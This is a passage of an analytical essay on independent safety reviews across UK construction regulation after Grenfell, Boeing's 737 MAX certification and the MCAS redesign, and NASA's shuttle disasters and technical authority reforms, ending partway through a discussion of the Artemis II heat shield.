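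In a 2009 review of construction deaths in Britain, quoted by Lingard and colleagues, Brace and co-authors reported that many designers still thought safety was "nothing to do with me". A smaller group wanted to help but did not know what good practice looked like. Atkinson and Westall noted in 2010 that many of the design changes made for safety were modest, such as adding rails or anchor points for harnesses. These help people working at height, but a more thorough redesign might let the crew assemble the same section of the structure on the ground.

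The 2015 regulations abolished the coordinator. On any project with more than one contractor, the client must now appoint a principal designer, who must be a designer with control over the pre-construction phase. The person or firm that leads the design therefore has the legal duty to plan, manage and monitor safety during that phase. This addresses the coordinator's lack of influence, because a lead architect needs only the client's permission to move a plant room.

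Replacing the coordinator with a principal designer also gives up some independence. Principal designers check work that is partly their own, for a client who pays their fees and may want the cheaper option. They may also know less about site hazards than the coordinator did. An architect could take the title and hire a former coordinator to do the work, which would recreate the old arrangement.

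It is still unclear whether the change made sites safer. British construction has too few deaths each year for the count to show the effect of one rule, and the count also varies with the amount of building and how HSE enforces the law. A better test would compare safety measures on similar projects from before and after 2015, scoring them as Lingard and colleagues did for their 43 pieces of work. Without such a comparison, the argument for the principal designer rests on the known faults of the coordinator role and the general evidence for early decisions.

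### Grenfell and the three gateways

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread up combustible cladding that contractors had fitted during a recent refurbishment. CDM was in force throughout that project, but its design duties mainly protect the people who build, clean and maintain a building. Residents' fire safety came under the building regulations, and the checks on compliance were weak. Designing Buildings' *The Building Safety Regulator*, a summary of a parliamentary report, explains that inspectors had conflicts of interest because companies could choose who inspected their work.

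Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of the Health and Safety Executive, led a government review after the Grenfell Tower fire, and the Building Safety Act 2022 followed its recommendations. The Act created the Building Safety Regulator and made it the building control authority for higher-risk buildings in England, so developers of these buildings can no longer choose their inspector. A higher-risk building is at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall and is a hospital, a care home or a building with at least two homes.

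The system has three review gates, which the Building Safety Regulator described in evidence to Parliament in 2025. The first, gateway one, is at the planning stage and took effect in August 2021, before the Act. HSE advises the local planning authority on fire safety matters that affect site layout, such as access for fire engines, and the authority decides how much weight to give the advice.

Gateway two is what Hackitt called a "hard stop". The developer submits full plans and may not begin building until the regulator approves them. A team that usually includes a building inspector and a fire safety specialist checks whether the design complies with the building regulations. According to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026), the team also checks how the developer will manage the project and whether the people working on it are competent. Under the old system,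 a developer could submit plans and start work without waiting for an answer, and developers of other buildings still can. The technical requirements hardly changed, but the Act changed who checks them and what a developer may do before the check is finished.

Gateway three comes when the work is complete. The developer must show that the building complies with the regulations and is safe to occupy, and nobody may move in until the regulator agrees. The Building Safety Regulator describes a case in which a fire engineer from the London Fire Brigade inspected a newly finished building and found several failures in its fire safety systems. The regulator refused approval and issued formal compliance notices, and the developer corrected the faults before any residents moved in. So a very late review with the power to refuse can change a building, at least when the fault is in equipment that engineers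 can repair or replace, though a missing staircase would have been much harder to fix.

Gateway one seems to have had most effect on staircases. HSE objected to 57% of the planning applications it saw in 2022, 35% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. Most of the early objections concerned buildings with a single staircase, often one that connected poorly with riskier areas such as covered car parks and refuse stores. The Building Safety Regulator credits the fall partly to developers thinking about fire earlier because they expected scrutiny. But new guidance also led developers to expect that tall residential buildings would need at least two staircases, and the regulator says this had a "profound effect" on designs. The objection rate doesn't separate the effect of the review from that of the guidance. Both reached architects when they could still add a second staircase by changing the drawings.

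### The queue at gateway two

The law gives the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building. For work on an existing one it has eight weeks, as Johnson and Bool, in *Unpacking the Building Safety Regulator reforms that aim to unlock high-rise delays*, note. It has missed both limits by a wide margin. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives these figures for the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026:

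| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 42 | 40 (95%) | 20 weeks |
| Repairs to external walls, including cladding | 122 | 113 (93%) | 32 weeks |
| Internal works | 218 | 199 (91%) | 30 weeks |
| NHS buildings | 21 | 18 (86%) | 20 weeks |

Another 1,687 applications were in progress at the end of the period, according to BCIS.

These waits are shorter than before. In August 2025 the regulator set up an Innovation Unit to handle new applications. Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026) reports that in the unit's first year its approval rate rose from 39% to 91% and the median time to approval fell from 43 weeks to 22.

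The approval rates overstate developers' chances because they exclude applications that the regulator rejected as invalid or that developers withdrew. FIS (2026), a trade body for interior contractors, counted 300 of these between 11 May and 1 August 2026, against 340 decisions. The regulator approved 82% of the applications it decided, but about 44% of all 640. Most of the 300 were for internal works. Only 15 were for new buildings, against 45 decisions, so the approval rate is less misleading there.

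Developers mainly complain that they cannot plan around such long and uncertain waits. *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings*, from the Chartered Institute of Building (CIOB), mentions applicants who waited over 40 weeks and lists inconsistent decisions and poor communication among the causes. The delays also affect safety. Tuahene (2025), in *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*, reports the committee's finding that slow decisions had delayed or discouraged the removal of dangerous cladding. A new tower endangers nobody while it waits 32 weeks for approval, but people are already living in the buildings with dangerous cladding.

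The regulator replies that many applications are poor. It told Parliament that a significant proportion did not adequately show how the building would comply with the regulations, and according to its November figures, well-prepared applications seem to go through about 50% faster. The reply has some merit, since an application that fails to explain how smoke will leave a corridor ought to be sent back. Under the old system, construction might have been well under way before anyone asked for that explanation.

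But according to the regulator's own records, much of the delay had causes other than weak applications. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025) includes a list of what was holding up the backlog of new-build cases, in which a building inspector appears 27 times and the applicant 11 times. Inspectors were scarce, and the regulator had at first relied on staff borrowed from other bodies. It had also published guidance late, because the detailed regulations arrived about a year behind schedule. When the industry produced its own guide to gateway two in July 2025, Hackitt told a House of Commons committee that it was "very welcome and long overdue". Some of the weak applications probably came from developers who did not know what a good application looked like.

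The government has since tried to speed up approval and reduce the amount of work that needs it. A package of reforms in June 2025 led to the Innovation Unit, and the regulator has been hiring its own specialists and letting some developers seek approval in stages. In January 2026 the regulator moved from HSE to a new body under the housing ministry, as MHCLG's *Improving proportionality and building safety outcomes in building control* (2026) describes. A plan for faster decisions on cladding followed in April. In July, according to BCLP's *Building safety updates on consultations concerning scope of HRB work* (2026), the government responded to consultations on reducing the range of work the system covers and opened another on emergency repairs.

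Other things besides gateway two also delay new homes. Of the homes the regulator counts as having passed it, 24,833 have not been started and 24,689 are under construction. It is too early to say whether the finished buildings will be safer, because no new building that went through gateway two has yet reached gateway three.

### Early advice and the power to refuse

Even a CDM coordinator who was appointed early enough could influence the design only if the designers chose to listen. The principal designer is much better placed to change a drawing, but can't easily resist a client who wants to proceed. The regulator can resist pressure from anyone, and it doesn't depend on the client for work.

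Gateway two comes before the builder has poured any concrete but after the architect has finished the plans. A refusal costs the developer design fees and delays the project by several months. That is far cheaper than rebuilding, but it is enough to make developers look for the smallest correction that will pass. Larger changes have to be made earlier, by the design team itself or through gateway one, where HSE can only advise.

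The threat of refusal may also help people inside the team. Before 2023, an architect who wanted another month to work out the fire barriers in a wall had to convince the client that the month was worth paying for. Now the architect can point out that the regulator may reject plans that leave out the barriers.

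## Boeing 737 MAX: a design changed after its safety assessment

No airline can carry passengers in a new model of airliner until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, a power much like the Building Safety Regulator's over tall blocks of flats. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and by March 2019 one piece of its flight-control software had contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had assessed the hazards of that software early in the programme, but nobody redid the analysis after Boeing's engineers made the software much more powerful in 2016.

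The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on company emails and interviews with managers. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its main technical findings match those of the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

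### What the software did

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, a model the FAA had first certified in 1967. The 737 sits low, so engineers had to mount the new engines further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In a steep, high-speed turn required in FAA testing, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back, but the rules require a smooth response.

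Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose measured a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a false high reading after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had had the same fault the day before. The crew that day survived because a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had done so. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian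 Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

An airliner has to be safe with a broken angle-of-attack sensor, even when poor maintenance is the cause. These sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Critics blamed the airlines' maintenance and training for the crashes, and a mechanic had just fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a refurbished sensor.

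### One sensor and a four-second pilot

Aircraft designers rate each possible failure by its consequences, and the rating determines how much protection the system needs. Under FAA guidance, no single part's failure should be able to cause a "catastrophic" condition. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS below that level, so it could let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time, although every 737 MAX carries two.

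The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would recognise the problem in one second and respond within another three. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced these times to guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and found no study supporting these figures. In FAA studies, some private pilots had taken many seconds, or even minutes, to deal with a malfunction.

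Boeing itself had similar evidence from November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but never told the FAA, and no rule required it to.

Boeing's probability calculation was also generous. A failure rated "hazardous", one level below catastrophic, must have a probability of no more than one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance that MCAS would fail by one in 1,000, to reflect how rarely the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions. With that multiplier, a system that fails one time in 10,000 meets the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this approach was not standard in the industry.

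Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the column.

### The change in March 2016

MCAS originally activated only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and a high G-force, as in a very steep turn, which airline passengers almost never experience. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Air pushes less hard on the tail of a slow aircraft, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Senior managers approved the change on 30 March 2016, a year before certification.

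| | Before March 2016 | As certified in 2017 | After the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for activation | High angle of attack and high G-force | High angle of attack, including at low speed and normal G-force | High angle of attack on both sensors |
| Sensors compared | One | One | Two |
| Most the stabiliser could move in one activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees | No more than the pilot can counter with the column |

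The change removed two things that had limited the harm from a faulty sensor. A false reading could now set off MCAS by itself in ordinary flight, where the G-force would previously have been too low. MCAS could also move the stabiliser further before a pilot reacted. At 0.27 degrees a second, it would have reached the old limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds and stopped. It needed about nine seconds to reach the new limit of 2.5 degrees, and could then start again. A pilot who took 10 seconds to react would face four times as much movement as before.

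Boeing did not reassess the system after the change or analyse what single or multiple failures would do to it. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment it had prepared for the FAA still described the old version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing had not identified how the change might affect pilots' workload. The chief project engineer, one of the two managers who approved the change, later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond.

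Some Boeing engineers asked the right questions. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. The same engineer raised concerns again in June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had repeatedly worked against the pilot's adjustments. When someone asked what a faulty reading would do, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A meeting on 22 June considered both problems. According to the notes, the repeated activation would be an "easy fix" but involved "no real requirement violation", and the participants saw no need for a redesign to deal with false readings, which they expected pilots to handle.

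A few hours after the managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle, which was responsible for the pilots' manual, for permission to leave MCAS out of it. Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which was no longer true. The FAA agreed to the request, and the officials who gave permission learned of the more powerful version only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew about the more powerful version when he made the request.

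Boeing says that it told the FAA about the expansion many times and that FAA staff saw the new version work during test flights. Boeing's account is consistent with the officials not knowing about the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments, so nobody could easily see what the whole system did. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 "issue papers" on points that needed special attention during certification, and none was specifically about MCAS.

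### Reviewers on Boeing's payroll

Like most aviation authorities, the FAA leaves much of the checking to manufacturers. Under delegated certification, selected engineers whom Boeing employs and manages, known as authorised representatives, check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the FAA's rules. This gives the FAA access to expertise it would struggle to hire. In 2019, about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliners.

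The FAA delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing at the start, and had delegated 79 of the 91 plans by November 2016. It initially kept control of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it delegated approval of one to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other because some information needed correcting, but also delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

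According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's hazard information arrived "much too late" for the FAA to influence the design. Its members believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That seems likely, since anyone with a full description of the system could easily have seen that it depended on one sensor. But FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, as they did with lightning protection on the 787, so the FAA might have noticed the problem and still accepted it.

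In November 2016, Boeing reported the results of an internal survey of its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. These figures may not hold for all the representatives, because those under pressure might have been keener to respond, or more afraid to. Those who felt pressure also may not have given in to it. Still, the FAA's oversight office interviewed representatives separately and made a formal finding about undue pressure, which Boeing had to correct.

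Pressure may help explain why warnings stayed inside the company. The engineer who asked about the single sensor was an authorised representative, and at least four representatives knew about the 10-second simulator test. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though it acknowledged that not telling the FAA didn't always break the rules. In a draft 2020 survey of the FAA's own safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much.

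### A promise about pilot training

Boeing had made some safety measures expensive before anyone proposed them. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX. The contract required Boeing to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective.

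The contract affected what people at Boeing were willing to consider, though it did not limit the FAA's legal powers. In 2013, managers rejected an engineer's request for a synthetic airspeed indicator, which would have given pilots a computed speed to compare with the measured one. They objected to the cost and to the risk that the indicator would lead to simulator training. In May that year, the chief project engineer listed adding MCAS as a concern for the training target.

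Boeing employees then agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also adjusts the stabiliser. They wrote that there might be a "greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was new. An authorised representative approved the plan. The description was technically accurate, and Boeing did call MCAS new in some of its communications with the FAA. Boeing's chief executive later said the company had left MCAS out of the manual to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful, but in their 2013 notes the employees mentioned only cost, certification and training.

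The contract and the omission from the manual limited later reviews. The FAA board that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS, so it could not judge whether pilots should practise for a false activation. Anyone at Boeing who recommended such practice in 2016 would have been asking the company to risk several hundred million dollars and give up one of the aircraft's main selling points, so it was much easier to conclude that pilots would manage without the training.

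### The repair and a rule for changed designs

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. The FAA's summary of the case (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its power to move the stabiliser among the safety issues. Boeing rewrote the software so that MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. The FAA also required simulator training.

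Most of this would have been fairly easy to change before certification. The engines were hard to move, but MCAS was software, and the second sensor was already on the aircraft. Boeing's promise about training was a bigger obstacle than the engineering. By March 2019, correcting the software meant grounding the whole fleet.

The FAA had the new version reviewed more thoroughly than the old one. It appointed an independent team of safety, system and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesign, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The 2016 version should also have had a new review. An early review covers only the design it examined, so a rule should require a new review when the design changes. The same applies to tests run on earlier snapshots of an AI model.

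Deciding which changes should require a new review is harder. If every small correction required a full review, the FAA could end up with a queue like the one for British building approvals. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended matching the depth of each assessment to the change's effect on the whole aircraft. It also said that manufacturers should report any change in what a system does as early as possible, whatever the system's preliminary hazard rating. This is important because a change can invalidate the assumptions behind the old rating. The 2016 changes to MCAS would have required a new review under almost any reasonable test, since engineers had raised its limit fourfold and extended it to new flight conditions.

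### Whether the reviewers became more independent

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and must report later design changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must set milestones during certification at which it checks whether a system has changed enough to count as novel. It must also check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates decisions on critical design features. Together these rules come close to requiring a new review when a design changes after its safety assessment, a requirement that was missing in 2016.

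Under the Act, the FAA also now approves each representative's appointment, representatives may contact FAA staff directly, and managers who interfere with their work can face fines, but the representatives are still Boeing employees.

An expert panel required by the Act published its findings on Boeing in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing had changed how it managed its representatives, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first, and the panel said this affected how well representatives could do their work. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over the company's safety culture.

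In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September it also proposed $3.1 million in fines for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the representative had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The case concerns a finished aircraft rather than a design, and the events happened too early to show whether Boeing improved after the panel's report. If the allegation is right, a reviewer could still be pressed to meet a delivery date three years after the Act.

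## NASA: launch decisions and the independent technical authority

NASA does not need an outside regulator's approval to launch its own astronauts. Its managers decide whether a spacecraft is safe enough, often when they are already behind schedule. After losing two space shuttles and 14 astronauts, the agency gave engineers outside each programme a formal say in these decisions, along with their own funding and chain of command.

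### Challenger: an old fault and a cold night

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup.

Engineers had known about the weakness for more than eight years. In a 1977 test, pressure inside the casing made a joint open slightly, although Thiokol had expected it to close. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. In October 1977 he called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" and recommended changing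 the joint. Ray's branch chief sent similar warnings to superiors in 1978 and 1979, apparently without getting a reply. The shuttle first flew in April 1981, so there was still time for a redesign.

After the shuttle's second flight, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second O-ring might not work as a backup, which meant that one failed seal could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver. In 1985 the first O-ring in another type of booster joint failed to seal at all, and gas burned part of the second. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, then imposed a "launch constraint", which required someone to deal with the problem before each flight. But Mulloy could waive the constraint, and did so for every flight up to Challenger's last. Senior managers apparently did not know the constraint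 existed. Marshall ordered new casings to test other joint designs while the shuttle kept flying.

By the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA could only launch Challenger or wait. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). An O-ring in a booster had to seal within a fraction of a second, but cold rubber springs back slowly. In Thiokol's laboratory, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with a moving metal surface, while one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, the O-ring had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

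Early that evening, Thiokol suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon to launch. In a teleconference later that night, its engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule could ground the shuttle until April.

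Thiokol normally had to show at a readiness review that its booster was ready to fly, but that night its engineers felt they had to prove it would fail. Roger Boisjoly, who knew the seals well, could describe jet-black soot behind an O-ring after the coldest launch, but could not put a number on the risk, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had presented the advice against launching, changed his position. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, noted that five of the seals held even on the day of the accident,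 so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

The engineers' case was stronger than they showed. In February 1984 NASA began testing the joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which seems to have made damage more common. The commission's table lists 15 shuttle flights between then and the accident. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F came back with heat damage, or at least traces of heat, on O-rings between the booster segments. Only two of the 11 warmer flights did. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1% chance that the six affected flights included all four cold ones. Choosing 65°F after seeing the results exaggerates the pattern somewhat, but the pattern was still a good reason to delay the launch until the afternoon.

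The people with the authority to stop the launch never heard about the argument. Mulloy's manager, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass it on. At about 11.30 p.m. the two men telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle programme. Mulloy told Aldrich that rough seas might cost NASA the boosters' parachutes but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director later told the commission that he would have stopped the countdown if he had known. He said this with hindsight, but Thiokol's original recommendation would have supported that decision.

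NASA then grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joint, as Ray had recommended in 1977.

### Columbia: requests for a photograph

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank 81 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle was due to land 16 days later, and NASA began its review while it was in orbit, before re-entry, the most dangerous part of the flight. Engineers wanted to know how badly the foam had damaged the wing, which a military telescope or satellite might have been able to photograph.

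The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit day by day. On 17 January, photo analysts who had seen the launch film asked for pictures. On the 19th, Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat-protection system, asked by email whether the crew would inspect the wing, and got no answer. On the 21st, a contractor's manager asked Lambert Austin, a NASA manager, about getting pictures, and Austin telephoned a military liaison office. The office started work on a request, although Austin had meant only to ask how to make one. That afternoon the team assessing the damage agreed that it needed pictures, and Rocha asked managers in his engineering division, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

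The engineers did not know that the damage was fatal. Their software, Crater, predicted that the foam had gone through the protective tiles, but it had usually overestimated damage in tests, so they discounted the result. Engineers had calibrated Crater on debris of up to three cubic inches, and this piece was about 400 times larger. The engineers assessing the damage paid less attention to the stronger panels on the wing's front edge, where the foam made the hole. Good pictures might have corrected both mistakes.

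By the afternoon of 17 January, before any analysis, shuttle managers had decided that the strike was not a safety problem. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, told a meeting on the 21st that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. She was more interested in why NASA had judged it safe to fly after earlier foam losses, because NASA would need the same justification for the next launch, about a month away. She wrote to the programme manager that day, "Rationale was lousy then and still is."

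The next morning Ham had the military request cancelled, after finding no one who would confirm a formal need for the pictures. Ham had not asked the damage assessment team, whose request had gone through the engineering division instead of the mission's chain of command. Rocha drafted an email saying the refusal bordered on irresponsible, but never sent it. The engineers needed the pictures to show that the wing might be badly damaged, but had to show this before they could get them. Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

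Ham may have been wrong that nothing could be done. NASA was already preparing another shuttle, Atlantis. A study for the board concluded that Atlantis might have reached the crew in time if managers had recognised the damage early. The rescue would have been hurried and dangerous.

*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* counts eight missed opportunities in the board's account of the flight. Some were individual errors, but the board mainly blamed how NASA had organised the shuttle programme.

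### A programme that set its own requirements

The shuttle's managers had to keep to a schedule and a budget, and they also controlled the technical requirements and could waive them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member whom Warwick quoted in FlightGlobal.

The programme also controlled much of the safety work. It bought safety services from NASA's field centres, so its managers decided how much checking to pay for. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, one official at the Johnson Space Center advised the programme on safety and also ran a pre-launch safety assessment for headquarters, so he was assessing his own work. This resembles the conflict of interest in delegated certification at Boeing, although NASA's safety staff were mostly public employees.

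After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office at headquarters but did not give it direct authority over safety staff elsewhere, who still depended on the programmes for funding. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for launch, so that it could block a launch. The board agreed that independent reviewers should be able to halt a flight, but did not think the third key was a perfect solution.

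The board preferred to take control of the technical requirements away from the programme. Its central proposal was a technical authority with "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them", according to the board's summary, reprinted by the news site Spaceflight Now. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would also analyse hazards and decide which events counted as abnormal.

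Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint on the O-rings himself. Before every flight, he would have had to persuade an engineer who had nothing to gain from launching on time. The shuttle's specifications also did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the orbiter, so the programme would have needed the same permission to keep flying with loose foam. Reviewers can therefore object when a part first fails to meet its requirement, much earlier than they could with only a launch-day veto.

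The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took the US Navy as its model. Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's ship and submarine reactors, keeps technical authority separate from programme management, and had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The board also cites the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks Air Force rockets from the design stage. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Neither comparison isolates the effect of independence, because Naval Reactors also trains its staff exceptionally thoroughly and keeps its directors for at least eight years, and the military and commercial launches probably differed in many ways besides who checked them.

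### Warrant holders, centre directors and formal dissent

NASA set up its Independent Technical Authority in early 2005. The agency's chief engineer led it and gave selected engineers "warrants", each covering a system such as the shuttle's main engines or a discipline such as structures. A warrant holder set the standards in that area and ruled on requests to depart from them. NASA funded this work with money from outside the programmes.

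Around 2006 Michael Griffin, then NASA's administrator, replaced the warrants with a system that runs through the field centres. Warrant holders had formed a second engineering hierarchy alongside the centres' own departments, where most of the expertise was. Authority now passes from the administrator through the chief engineer and the centre directors to the engineers they assign to each programme. Safety and crew health have separate lines of authority. Programmes still don't pay for these roles, but the engineers work alongside the programme team every day. They are likely to hear about problems sooner than a warrant holder would have, but may find it harder to oppose colleagues.

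The revised system also returns to the programme some of the authority the board wanted to remove. Programme managers decide what a spacecraft must do and formally accept its risks. The technical authorities are responsible for engineering and safety standards and must approve any departure from them. When a decision leaves some risk to people, the technical authorities must also agree that the risk is acceptable, and the astronauts or their representative must consent to it.

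Anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while disagreeing, or raise a formal dissent. For a dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of both the programme and the technical authority. If the managers there can't settle the matter, it goes up another level, as far as the administrator, whose decision is final. This process addresses two failures from the shuttle years, since Reinartz could not have kept a formal dissent to himself and Rocha would have had somewhere to send his email. But a dissent does not automatically stop the work, and a manager may continue at the programme's own risk while others consider the dissent.

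An early test came in June 2006, before the shuttle's second flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded their opposition to launching until engineers had redesigned some foam on the tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would leave less time for the remaining flights. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the crew would have this refuge and did not appeal. The flight returned safely, and NASA redesigned the foam later. Unlike Aldrich in 1986, Griffin knew what his reviewers thought, but their dissent did not change the launch date or the tank before the flight.

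### Artemis II: the old shield on a new path

NASA faced a similar choice over Orion, the capsule it built to take astronauts to the Moon. When Orion returned from its first lunar flight, the uncrewed Artemis I, in 2022, charred material had broken off its heat shield in more than 100 places. NASA had already built a shield of the same design for Artemis II, which would carry four people, and fitted it to that mission's capsule before finding the cause of the damage.

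The investigation took until December 2024, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. On Artemis I, Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped back out and come in again, which gave NASA more choice over where it landed. NASA found that heat built up inside the shield between the two dips and produced gas. The shield's material, Avcoat, was not porous enough in most places to let the gas out, so pressure cracked the outer layer. The more porous patches did not crack.

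NASA had tested the skip on the ground before the flight, but at much higher heating rates than Orion encountered. The stronger heat formed a porous layer of char that let the gas escape, so the fault did not appear. This review came early enough to change the design, but the tests did not reproduce the flight conditions.

After Artemis I, engineers took about 200 samples from the heat shield, ran 121 heat tests and reproduced the cracking. They concluded that the existing shield would keep the Artemis II crew safe if the capsule re-entered on a different path. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* describes the new path as more direct, like Apollo's, but with a less accurate landing and a less comfortable ride. NASA saved the more porous Avcoat for later capsules. It also pointed out that temperatures inside Artemis I had stayed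 in the mid-70s Fahrenheit, so a crew would have survived.

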